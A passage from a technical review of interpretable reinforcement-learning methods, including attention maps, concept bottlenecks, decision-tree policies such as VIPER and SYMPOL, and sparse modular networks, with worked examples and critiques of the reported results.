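| Enduro | 3,808 | 3,851 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 3,943 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 1,670 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 2,562 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The coarse design lost almost no score, although its high average in Space Invaders has a standard deviation of over 13,000. The sharp design lost score in five of six games, partly because it sums the features from all locations to fit in memory, which discards information about where things are. When the researchers made the coarse design do the same, its scores fell too, so the sharp design's loss may come more from this summing than from its sharper maps.

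*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) tests a newer interpretable feature extractor with only one algorithm, a fast variant of Rainbow, because training takes so long. Given how Yang and colleagues' module performed under PPO, anyone using another algorithm should measure the extractor's effect on performance again.

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues also compared the attention maps with recordings of where human players looked. No design was clearly best. They say all the designs did better than chance, but the coarse design scored 0.453 in Seaquest on one measure where chance is 0.5. An agent can play well using different cues from a person's, so a close match with human gaze would not prove that a map is correct.

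### Penalising spread-out attention

An attention layer can give nearly equal weight to every cell, and its map is then of little use. In a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues (2019) added a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights $p_i$:

$$L + \lambda H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For a 7-by-7 map, the entropy is 3.89 when all 49 cells have equal weight, 1.39 when four cells share all the weight equally, and zero when one cell has all the weight. This entropy is separate from the policy's entropy.

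They rebuilt Yang and colleagues' agent with PPO and trained it on six Atari games for 10 million frames. At $\lambda = 0.0005$ the maps became visibly more concentrated, with no noticeable loss of score. BeamRider was uninformative because no agent learned to play it well in that time. They report the results only as charts, so small losses would be hard to see. They expect a strong penalty to hurt the score, because an agent sometimes has to relate objects that are far apart.

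The penalty makes the attention map tidier but doesn't necessarily make the agent depend on fewer pixels. Even a cell that gets all the weight draws on up to 18% of the frame. Cells with very low weights can also still influence the agent, because the layers after the attention can amplify their signal.

### Why attention weights can mislead

Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions mostly for text classifiers. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based scores, and that substituting very different weights hardly changed the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with its other layers, so changing the weights alone afterwards proves little. They added that an explanation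 can be useful without being the only one possible.

For someone inspecting a policy, the basic difficulty is that an attention weight shows how much of a cell's features get through, and later layers decide what to do with them. Suppose that a driving agent gives a weight of 0.9 to its own car and 0.1 to a truck. Let $c$ and $t$ be the features of the car and the truck, and let the next layer multiply them by 0.1 and 20. The agent's preference for steering left over right is then

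$$0.9\times0.1\,c + 0.1\times20\,t = 0.09c + 2t$$

The truck's feature counts 22 times as much as the car's, although its attention weight is one-ninth as large.

A high weight can also reflect the value of the situation without affecting the choice of action. In Enduro, the player has to pass a certain number of cars each day. With 13 cars left to pass, the high weights in one of region-sensitive Rainbow's maps moved from the road to the counter on the screen. Yang and colleagues compare this to a runner celebrating before the finish line, but they saw no effect on the agent's driving. A simpler explanation is that the counter predicts when the rewards will stop, which matters for estimating $Q$ whichever way the agent steers.

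Attention maps are therefore best used to suggest what to test. If a map marks the truck, an engineer can move or remove the truck and see whether the agent's action changes. She should also try some objects that the map doesn't mark, since the example above shows that a low weight doesn't rule out a large effect.

### Newer attention methods

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes attention that reweights features with a mask from attention that works on patches of the image. One patch-based design passes on only the best $K$ patches. Discarding a patch limits its influence more strictly than giving it a small weight, because a discarded patch can affect the action only by influencing which patches the agent selects. According to the survey, attention-based agents may still generalise poorly to new settings or to scenes with many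 distractions.

Recent methods often give the attention layer its own training signal. *TaskSense* (2026) adds an 8-by-8 grid of attention to an agent with a *world model*, a network that predicts how the environment will change. It also trains an *inverse model*, which predicts the action the agent took between two observations. On a simulated running cheetah, attention stayed on the legs even when the researchers changed the background picture at every step. When they removed the inverse model, attention spread over the image. This suggests that trainers can't rely on the main training objective to produce a focused map. However, an inverse model would favour the legs because the agent controls them, so a task with hazards outside the agent's control would be a harder test.

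*Gaze on the Prize* (2025) restricts the shape of the attention instead. The agent looks at the image through a single Gaussian region, described by five numbers that set its position, size and tilt. It learns where to look through a *contrastive loss*, which compares examples that had different returns. A single ellipse is easy for a person to read, but it cannot cover two widely separated objects without also covering everything between them. It could therefore suit some tasks less well, such as those where Yang and colleagues' agents used one map for the player's character and another for a distant object, as they usually did.

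## Policies built from named concepts, decision trees and rules

An attention map can mark the truck ahead without showing why a driving policy brakes for it. A *concept bottleneck* narrows down the possible reasons by making the policy choose its actions from named quantities, such as "distance to the truck". If a short decision tree or a few rules make that choice, an engineer can read the whole reason for each action.

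### From observation to concepts to action

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for image classifiers in 2020. The version for policies has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns the observation $s$ into a short list of concept values, and an action part $f$ turns those values into action probabilities:

$$\pi(\cdot|s) = f(g(s))$$

The action part never receives the image. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) used 12 concepts for DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The concepts are the positions of the agent, key and door, the agent's direction, whether the door is open, and whether each of the four neighbouring squares is free.

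The usual training loss is

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda_C L_C$$

where $L_{RL}$ is the ordinary loss of an algorithm such as PPO and $L_C$ measures how far the concept values are from their correct labels. For categories $L_C$ is the cross-entropy, and for numbers it is the squared error. Without $L_C$, the units would come to carry whatever helps to earn reward, and the names would mean nothing.

The trainer also has to choose the list of concepts. If the list for DoorKey left out the key's position, the agent would have to search for the key blindly, however well it was trained.

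### How many labels, and from whom?

Joint training with this loss needs concept labels for every observation the agent encounters. The joint method that Ye and colleagues used for comparison required between 1 and 15 million labels. Their own method, LICORICE, spreads a small budget of labels over several rounds.

1. Run the current policy and keep a random fraction of its observations, since consecutive frames are nearly identical.
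2. Train five concept predictors on the labels collected so far.
3. Request labels for the observations on which the five disagree most. If three predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the disagreement score is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$.
4. Train $g$ on all the labels.
5. Freeze $g$, train $f$ with PPO, and start the next round with the improved policy.

The rounds matter because the policy reaches new situations as it improves. Early in training on DoorKey, it rarely opens the door, so labels from that stage would give $g$ few examples of open doors.

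In the table, 100% is the return of a PPO agent that receives the true concepts. The last column gives the results when GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, supplied the labels.

| Task | Observations labelled in joint training | Observations labelled in LICORICE | Return, correct labels | Return, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole from images | 4 million | 500 | 100% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 83% |
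| DynamicObstacles | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | 22% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 13% |

The method does save labelling, but each labelled observation needs a value for every concept, so the 300 observations in DoorKey require 3,600 values and the 5,000 in Pong require 35,000. The labels treated as correct came from the simulators' source code or the games' memory, not from people, so the experiment shows how many labels the method needs but not how accurately people would supply them.

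GPT-4o was inaccurate on exact positions and speeds, and got the ball's position in Pong wrong about 99% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a trainer can check any labeller by comparing a few dozen of its answers with correct ones before paying for thousands.

Removing parts of LICORICE usually hurt performance. The return on cart-pole fell to 53% with a single round of labelling, and the return on DoorKey fell to 78% without the random thinning of frames. The case for requesting labels where the predictors disagree is less clear. The return on DynamicObstacles fell to 58% without this step, but the concept error was still 0.00, so bad concepts can't have caused the fall. Some of the five training runs may just have failed.

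### Leakage

A concept unit can carry more information than its name suggests. This is called *leakage*, and it makes the explanation wrong even when the concept values look accurate.

Suppose a driving policy has a unit for "truck ahead", trained towards 1 when there is a truck and 0 when there isn't. When a truck is present, $g$ outputs 0.97 on a dry road and 0.93 on a wet one. Both round to 1, so the concept looks correct. But $f$ can use the unit's output $c$ to compute $100(c - 0.95)$, which is $+2$ on a dry road and $-2$ on a wet one, and brake earlier in the wet. An engineer reading the concepts would wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't respond to the state of the road. The concept loss hardly discourages this, because it is only 0.03 at an output of 0.97 and 0.07 at 0.93, which is small compared with the benefit of fewer crashes.

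Intervening on the concept can expose the leak. Setting the unit to exactly 1 whenever there is a truck makes every value of the concept correct, but it also removes the information about the road that the policy was using, so the return drops. If a policy gets worse when its concepts become more accurate, it was probably relying on information that the concepts' names don't describe.

The drop may also occur because the action part never received exactly 1 in training and reacts strangely to it. Overwriting the unit with 0.95, its average when a truck is present, avoids this problem. The engineer can also set the unit to 0 while the truck is still there. If the policy still brakes, it is getting the information from another unit.

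Ye and colleagues also tested interventions, but they first added noise to the concept values, for example by changing each discrete concept at random 20% of the time. When they then restored the true values one concept at a time, the return recovered. This shows that the policy uses its concepts and that a person can correct them, but it can't reveal a leak. Testing for a leak would require replacing the outputs of $g$ with the true values without adding noise first.

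In Pong, LICORICE got 24% of the concept values wrong and still reached the maximum return. A simpler baseline, which labelled only the first 5,000 observations, got 54% wrong and reached 98% of the maximum. The errors may be harmless, because each concept has dozens or hundreds of possible values and a miss by one pixel counts as wrong. Or $f$ may have adapted to the errors, so that "ball at row 40" doesn't mean what an engineer would think. The return would be the same in either case, so the test is worth running.

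Some design choices reduce leakage. For discrete concepts, LICORICE passes only the most probable category to $f$, so $f$ can't use extra information in the exact probabilities. Freezing $g$ while $f$ trains also prevents the reward from pushing extra information into the concepts, as it can in joint training. Some leakage is still possible because $f$ can learn to exploit consistent mistakes in $g$, such as a tendency to report the door as open whenever the key is in a corner.

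### SCoBots and the Pong shortcut

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) avoid most of the problem in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* by writing the concepts as fixed formulas. Their successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots) have several stages.

1. An object extractor lists the objects in the last frames, with properties such as position, size and colour.
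2. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle, or an object's velocity.
3. A small network, trained with PPO, chooses an action from the relations.
4. A decision tree learns to copy that network and replaces it.

No concept loss is needed, because training doesn't change what "distance" means. But the policy does need an extractor to supply the objects. In the experiments, the extractor read them from the game's memory, which is nearly perfect but isn't available when the input comes from a camera. To imitate a worse extractor, Delfosse and colleagues dropped 5% of the detections and shifted positions by about three pixels. Performance fell noticeably in only one of nine Atari games, Kangaroo, though they ran this test with the network from step 3 and not the final tree.

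The tree for Pong based its decisions on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%, so an agent can play well by following its opponent. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents rely on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers.

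They then hid the opponent's paddle while it kept playing. The SCoBots dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep agents trained on images. Hiding an object could confuse any network, whatever it had learned. A useful check on this explanation is a second variant, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

Saliency maps of the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible for a player trying to get the ball past an opponent. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that such maps may be unfaithful. A milder reading is that the maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but people misjudged why it mattered. The tree left less room for guessing because it showed the relation that the policy used.

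To fix this, they deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5 on normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could now play with the opponent hidden.

The table compares agents without such guidance, guided agents and deep PPO agents trained on images. All of them trained for 20 million frames.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | PPO from images |
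|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |

Delfosse and colleagues describe SCoBots as at least on par with deep agents on every game, but the guided agent was clearly worse at Boxing. This may be because its designers had removed the boxers' previous positions as unnecessary, which left it no way to compute their speed. Much of the gain in Kangaroo and Skiing comes from extra rewards that the deep agents did not get.

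Those rewards were hard to get right. In Skiing, the player must pass between pairs of flags. When Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the agent for its position relative to the flags, it learned to stop between them and stay there, so they had to add a reward for speed. Readable concepts made it easy to express a new reward, but didn't ensure that the reward would produce the intended behaviour.

The relations also keep the tree small. Each split in an ordinary decision tree compares one input with one threshold, so a tree can't directly test whether the ball is higher than the paddle and has to approximate this diagonal boundary with steps. If both heights are spread evenly over the screen, a tree that divides one height into 25 bands and gives each band a threshold for the other needs 49 splits and still gets 1% of cases wrong. If the difference in height is an input, one split is enough.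 When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees got worse on six of the nine games, while the networks, which can compute differences themselves, got worse on one.

### A small tree, read aloud

CartPole is a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy observes the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle $\theta$ and its angular velocity $\omega$, with positive values to the right. The following tree is an invented example with a depth of two, so it tests two conditions before choosing each action.

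- If the pole is swinging left ($\omega \le 0$):
  - if it leans more than 0.05 radians to the right, push right;
  - otherwise, push left.
- If the pole is swinging right ($\omega > 0$):
  - if it leans more than 0.05 radians to the left, push left;
  - otherwise, push right.

At $\theta = 0.08$ and $\omega = -0.4$, the pole leans right but is swinging back to the left, so the tree pushes right to speed its return to upright. The policy is to push the way the pole is swinging, unless the pole leans more than about three degrees the other way.

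The tree's weakness is also easy to find. It never tests the cart's position, so its rules would not stop the cart from drifting more than 2.4 units from the centre, which ends the episode. With a neural network, an engineer might discover such a weakness only by watching long episodes.

### Copying a network into a tree

The best-known way to get a decision-tree policy is to train a neural network and then train a tree to imitate it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a form of policy distillation that does this and gives more weight to mistakes that would lose more reward.

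1. Let the network act, and record its observations and actions.
2. Resample the records so that each observation appears in proportion to its weight $w(s)$.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm for growing trees.
4. Let the tree act. Label every observation it meets with the action that the network would have chosen, and add these to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best.

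The weight is the gap between the network's expected return and what it would get after the worst available action:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A position where a wrong push would drop the pole and lose 150 points appears in the training sample 150 times as often as an easier position where a wrong push would lose one point. When the network has no $Q$, Bastani and colleagues use $\log\pi(a|s)$ instead. This works less well if the network is confident about choices that hardly matter, because the method treats confidence as a sign of importance.

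The weighting made the trees much smaller. On Pong, with the ball and paddle described by seven numbers, VIPER needed 769 nodes, counting both splits and final actions, to match the network's perfect score of 21. DAGGER, an older method that follows similar steps without the weights, needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

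Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove how they will behave. In a simplified Pong, their 31-node tree played perfectly in tests. But a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. They added one node at the top of the tree to handle that case, and the program proved that the revised tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

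### Why copying loses return

A small tree often can't reproduce what the network does. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the network well. Smooth control is especially difficult because a tree must approximate a curve with a limited number of steps. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

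Mistakes also add up, because one wrong action can lead to positions that the tree was trained on less. Step 4 of VIPER reduces this effect by collecting observations while the tree chooses the actions.

Training a tree to imitate a network can also reduce performance, because the tree that acts most like the network may be a poor one for the task. Suppose a network parks a car along a smooth curve. A small tree might park nearly as well by driving straight and turning once, but imitation would count most of those actions as errors. VIPER's weights change which errors count most, but the tree is still trained to match the network's actions.

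### Training the tree directly

The alternative is to train the tree on reward from the start. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) does this with SYMPOL, which replaces PPO's policy network with a decision tree.

A hard split has no useful gradient. If a split tests whether the pole's velocity exceeds 0.1 and the velocity is 0.4, moving the threshold to 0.11 doesn't change the test's result. The derivative with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation can't adjust the threshold.

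SYMPOL gets around this with a *straight-through* gradient. On the way forward, the split on input $s_i$ with threshold $\tau$ computes

$$\text{round}\big(\sigma(s_i - \tau)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. For the example, $\sigma(0.3) = 0.57$, which rounds to 1, so the agent follows one branch completely. On the way back, the software pretends that the rounding isn't there and uses the slope of the sigmoid, here 0.24. The threshold can then move in response to the reward.

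The same trick lets the tree learn which input to test. Each split stores a score for every input and tests only the one with the highest score. The backward pass ignores this selection and updates all the scores, so the split can switch to a different input later.

The resulting gradient is only a guess at the effect of a change, because the output doesn't vary smoothly. It also shrinks for inputs far from the threshold, just as the gradient of a confident policy does, so the inputs should stay in a moderate range.

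Training a tree this way is unstable, since a change to the top split can send most observations down different branches. To counter this, Marton and colleagues collect more experience before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and enlarge the batches at the same rate. The critic stays an ordinary network, which doesn't need to be interpretable because it only helps with training and never chooses an action.

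They compared SYMPOL with trees copied from a PPO network using a simplified version of VIPER, which they found performed about as well as the original for small trees. They also tested a *soft tree*, which sends every observation partly down all its branches. Soft trees are easy to train but hard to read, and converting one after training is another common way to get a hard tree. The table gives average returns over five training runs with five test episodes each.

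| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Soft tree | Soft tree made hard | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −205 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | −124 | −221 | 241 |
| Mountain Car | 94 | 97 | 96 | −4 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 | −191 |

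The soft trees give the clearest example of how much performance a policy can lose in conversion. On CartPole, converting the soft tree to a hard one cut its return from 500 to 128. SYMPOL avoids this step because it directly trains the tree that chooses the actions.

Marton and colleagues call this "no information loss", which is true of the conversion but easy to misread, because restricting the policy to a tree still lowers performance. On LunarLander, where 200 usually counts as solving the task, SYMPOL scored −57 and the network scored 241. Copying was also good enough on Acrobot and Mountain Car, where the larger copied tree did slightly better than SYMPOL.

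The comparison may slightly favor SYMPOL, because it had 60 rounds of tuning to find settings that gave a good tree, while the copied trees came from a network tuned for its own return. But the gap on Pendulum is probably too large for tuning alone to explain. On one grid world with lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, beating both copied trees (0.458 and 0.799) and the network (0.760).

Reading one of these trees revealed a problem that the score did not show. In DistShift, a grid world where the goal and the lava stay in the same places throughout training, the agent always succeeded. The tree had no rules about reaching the goal. Its rules amounted to keeping an empty square on the agent's left and not stepping into lava, which was enough to follow the wall to the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from the rules. After they trained it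 with random positions, the new tree included rules for finding the goal.

SYMPOL trains quickly, at under 30 seconds per million steps. Marton and colleagues also ran it with A2C, another actor-critic algorithm, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) claims that it can extend to any reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients. SYMPOL is therefore probably the method to try first when the tree has to be small and training from scratch is possible. Copying makes more sense when a good network already exists and new training in the environment would require a lot of resources.

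### Weighting imitation by what each action costs

VIPER needs a teacher that can answer questions throughout training. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, use recorded play instead. Their method, EXPLAIN, trains a linear policy, which multiplies each input by a weight for each action and adds up the results. The student $\pi_\theta$ learns from the expert $\pi_E$ by maximising

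$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,A^E(s,a)\Big] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_\theta(a|s) - \pi_E(a|s)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $A^E(s,a)$ is the action's advantage over the expert's average and $\eta$ sets the importance of plain imitation.

Suppose the expert always buys and the student sells 10% of the time. Selling costs 0.01 in a quiet market and 5 just before a sharp rise. The imitation term is 0.02 in both cases, but the advantage term is −0.001 in the quiet market and −0.5 before the rise, so training focuses on correcting the second decision. VIPER makes a similar adjustment, but it weights a whole observation by its worst action. EXPLAIN distinguishes between the actions, so a harmless deviation is penalized only lightly even where another action would be disastrous.

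An implementation should sum over all the actions, as in the formula. If it uses only the action the expert took, and the expert always takes its best one, the advantage is always zero and the first term has no effect on training. Dispoto and colleagues record the expert's value for every action, which makes the sum possible.

The pendulum task used to test EXPLAIN has 100 actions, many of which have the same effect. Plain imitation penalises the student for choosing a different but equivalent action, and adding the advantage term gave a higher and steadier return. The actions were designed to create this situation, so the result is a demonstration more than a typical case. On Mountain Car, where small errors matter less, plain imitation was enough.

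In a trading task, the student's weights amounted to one rule: buy when demand exceeds supply at the best current prices, and sell when supply exceeds demand. This is far easier to understand than the expert, a large collection of trees. But the task had no transaction costs, and trading so readily might lose money if it did.

When only the teacher acts during distillation, as here, the student isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. A linear policy also can't express "brake only if the truck is close *and* the road is wet" unless someone supplies that combination as an input.

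### When a tree stops being readable

A person may read a decision tree to understand one decision or the whole policy. Understanding one decision requires reading every condition on the path to it, while understanding the whole policy requires reading one rule for each leaf, or end point. If every split has two branches, the tree has about half as many rules as nodes.

| Tree | Nodes | Rules |
|---|---|---|
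| VIPER on cart-pole | 3 | 2 |
| CartPole illustration above | 7 | 4 |
| SYMPOL, average | 50.5 | about 26 |
| Copied tree of depth 5, average | 60.3 | about 31 |
| Copied tree of depth 8, average | 291.6 | about 146 |
| VIPER on Pong | 769 | 385 |
| VIPER on half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,879 |

At ten seconds per rule, reading SYMPOL's average tree takes about four minutes, the Pong tree an hour, and the half-cheetah tree more than 13 hours. Understanding a tree takes more than reading its rules, because they interact over the course of an episode.

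None of these researchers tested how large a tree can get before people lose track of it. A reasonable rule of thumb is that a person can grasp a whole policy up to a depth of four or five, or at most 16 or 32 rules, and can still follow any single decision at a depth of eight. A tree with thousands of rules is useful mainly for automated verification, which was VIPER's purpose.

How easy a decision tree is to interpret depends as much on its inputs as on its size. An engineer would learn almost nothing from a tree that tests the brightness of pixel 2,714, even if it had only three nodes.

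### Logic rules and hybrids

A tree over object positions has a fixed set of inputs, so it needs separate splits for enemy 1, enemy 2 and enemy 3. A logic rule can contain variables, as in "jump if *any* enemy is close", so it still works when a fourth enemy appears. NUDGE, a 2023 method from Delfosse and colleagues, uses a trained network to guide the search for such rules, then learns how much weight to give each one. Marton and colleagues point out that trees are better at comparing numbers with thresholds, which matters for continuous observations. Rules also need someone to define concepts like "close". BlendRL, from Shindo and colleagues in 2024, combines a logic policy with a neural one to deal with missing concepts. The agent can then handle situations that its rules don't cover, but the rules explain only part of its behaviour, and anyone reading them also needs to know how much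 the network influenced a given action.

### Modules that answer questions

*Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) trains an agent to answer questions as well as act. The network has a shared encoder, a module that chooses the action, and a separate module for each kind of question, such as which squares the agent can reach within a given number of steps, how far away a goal is, or which of two goals is preferable.

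The table shows results on small grid worlds. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true sets of reachable squares share, divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Overlap for reachable squares | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Zakershahrak presents the second row as a surprising separation between knowledge and control, but it is less surprising given that this agent had no reward-based training. The last row is more useful in practice because it shows that getting good answers lowered the return by about 8%. Giving each kind of question its own module also helped, and removing these modules reduced the overlap by 0.18. Training needs correct answers computed from the environment's rules, and these are easy to get in a grid world but much harder for a warehouse robot.

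The answers describe the environment, but the policy may not use them. A robot could correctly report that it can reach the loading dock and then drive into a wall, because its action module doesn't take the reachability module's output as input. Changing the robot's answer about the dock would therefore have no effect on where it goes, whereas a concept bottleneck computes the action from the named values, so changing a value can change the action.

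## Sparse and modular networks

In an ordinary policy network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so steering and braking may not have separate parts, and an engineer usually can't switch off one without affecting the other. Zakershahrak avoided this problem by choosing the modules before training. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, let them form during training by penalizing every connection, and long connections more heavily. Most connections then shrink to almost nothing, and the rest form groups that control different actions.

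### A cost for long connections

The idea comes from brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *Seeing is Believing*. Long nerve fibres use energy and take up space, so a brain benefits from having neurons that communicate close together. The neurons of an artificial network have no location, and reordering a layer doesn't change what the network computes. Liu and colleagues therefore give every neuron a position, so each connection has a length.

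Soligo and colleagues do the same for a policy. The coordinate $y$ is the neuron's layer, and $x$ is its place within the layer. The first version of their paper, *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds this connection cost to the PPO loss:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|, \qquad d_{ij} = \sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2 + (y_i-y_j)^2}$$

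The sum covers all pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting neurons $i$ and $j$. If all the distances were equal, this would be the standard L1 penalty, which makes networks sparse but not modular.

The published version replaces $|w_{ij}|$ with a logarithmic function of it. The slope of $\ln(1+|w|)$, for example, is 1 at zero and 0.25 at $|w| = 3$. The penalty therefore pushes small weights towards zero more strongly than the large ones that the policy needs.

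The distance formula in the published paper adds the two $y$ coordinates instead of subtracting them, which must be a misprint. An appendix gives the range of distances as 1 to $\sqrt2$. Subtraction produces this range if neighbouring layers are one unit apart and each layer is one unit wide, while addition would produce larger values. The paper's first version subtracts the coordinates, as do Liu and colleagues, and an implementation should too.

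That range makes the preference for short connections fairly weak, since the penalty on the longest connection is only 41% larger than the penalty on the shortest. In some of Liu and colleagues' experiments, it is about 21 times as large.

Unlike the gradient penalty on $\log\pi$, an L1 penalty can't be reduced by scaling up the policy's weights to make it more confident, because doubling every weight doubles the penalty. It also exerts the same pull toward zero on a weight of 3 as on a weight of 0.2, so the smaller one reaches zero first.

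### Moving neurons, pruning and fine-tuning

Gradient descent can leave a layer badly arranged. Suppose that input $a$ is directly across from hidden neuron $g$ at one end of their layers, and input $b$ is directly across from $h$ at the other end. Input $a$ connects only to $h$ and $b$ only to $g$, each with a weight of 2. Before multiplying by $\lambda_{cc}$, the L1 version of the cost is $2\sqrt2 + 2\sqrt2 \approx 5.7$. Swapping the positions of $g$ and $h$ reduces it to 4 without changing what the network computes, because each neuron keeps its connections. To reach the same arrangement, gradient descent would have to shrink two useful connections and grow two others, which would probably make the policy worse along the way.

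The full procedure is as follows.

1. Train the policy with PPO and the connection cost for 4 million frames.
2. At regular intervals during this training, add up the absolute weights into and out of each hidden neuron. Take the neurons with the highest totals (the first version took ten per layer). For each one, find the swap within its layer that lowers the connection cost most, and make the swap if it lowers the cost at all.
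3. Prune the network by setting the smallest weights to zero.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights for 2 million frames.

This schedule prunes the network two-thirds of the way through training, but an appendix gives the pruning point as 80%. Someone repeating the work could instead prune once the return levels off.

In the first version, Soligo and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. They judged by eye that the L1 penalty alone, the L1 penalty with swaps, and the distance-based penalty without swaps all gave less clearly separated networks than the full combination.

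### Modules for separate directions

The policies were trained on three small grid worlds. In the first, the agent must reach a goal while three balls move around at random. In the second, it must go to the correct key. The third is a three-dimensional version of the first. The policy receives coordinates instead of an image.

In all three, the networks formed separate modules for movement along different axes. In the plots from the first version, the two modules shared features in the first layer but were separate in later layers. This makes sense because a module that chooses between left and right also needs vertical coordinates. A ball in the next column blocks a step to the right only if it is in the agent's row or about to enter it.

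| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Two of 64 units | Two of 32 units |
| Tasks | One | Three |
| Loss of return when modules emerge | 13.7% to 20.6% | 11.4%, 12.5% and 0.8% |
| Extra training time | 23% | 17% |
| Parameters removed | 85% | About 90% or more |

A network with eight input coordinates, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output for each of four possible moves has 1,408 connection weights. Removing 90% of them leaves about 140, few enough to draw on a page. In the first version, an ordinary PPO network could lose only 10% of its parameters before its average performance fell.

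The loss of return is considerable for such simple tasks. In the first version, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. If the reported returns are undiscounted, a drop of 13.7% means about one in seven of the episodes that used to succeed now fails. The published version loses less return, but it also uses a different penalty, network size and training schedule, so we can't tell which change helped.

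$\lambda_{cc}$ must also be chosen carefully. In the first version, modules appeared in some of the ten random seeds at 0.0004 and in all of them above 0.0014, but the return began to collapse at 0.0028. The range that reliably produces modules without this collapse therefore spans only a factor of two.

Modularity doesn't always reduce performance. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* reports that agents with largely separate modules for state, value and action learned a navigation task more efficiently and generalised better than the other agents it compares. But the researchers built these modules into the network, whereas Soligo and colleagues had to remove most of the connections from a fully connected network.

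### Finding the modules automatically

A person can spot two modules in a drawing of 140 connections but not in a network with a million. Soligo and colleagues therefore use *community detection*, which looks for groups of nodes with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The standard score for a division into groups is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

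where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of neuron $i$'s connections, and $m$ is the total for the network. The factor $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the strength one would expect if the connections were arranged at random, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the groups. The Louvain algorithm searches for a high $Q$ by moving neurons between groups and merging groups.

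A high $Q$ doesn't mean the groups are useful. With $\gamma = 1$, two equal groups with no connections between them score 0.5, the most that any division into two can score. The first version reports a 340% increase over a baseline of 0.12, or about 0.53, so the algorithm was probably dividing the networks into more than two groups, unless the figure means 3.4 times the baseline, or about 0.41. Soligo and colleagues noticed that the groups it found didn't match the two modules they could see. A likely reason is that neurons in the same layer never connect to each other, so a module that runs from input to output can look like several groups.

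Their first solution was to take the second eigenvector of the connection matrix, which gives each neuron a number, and split the neurons at the largest gap between these numbers. The resulting groups matched the visible modules, but a single split gives only two groups, and the three-dimensional task has three axes.

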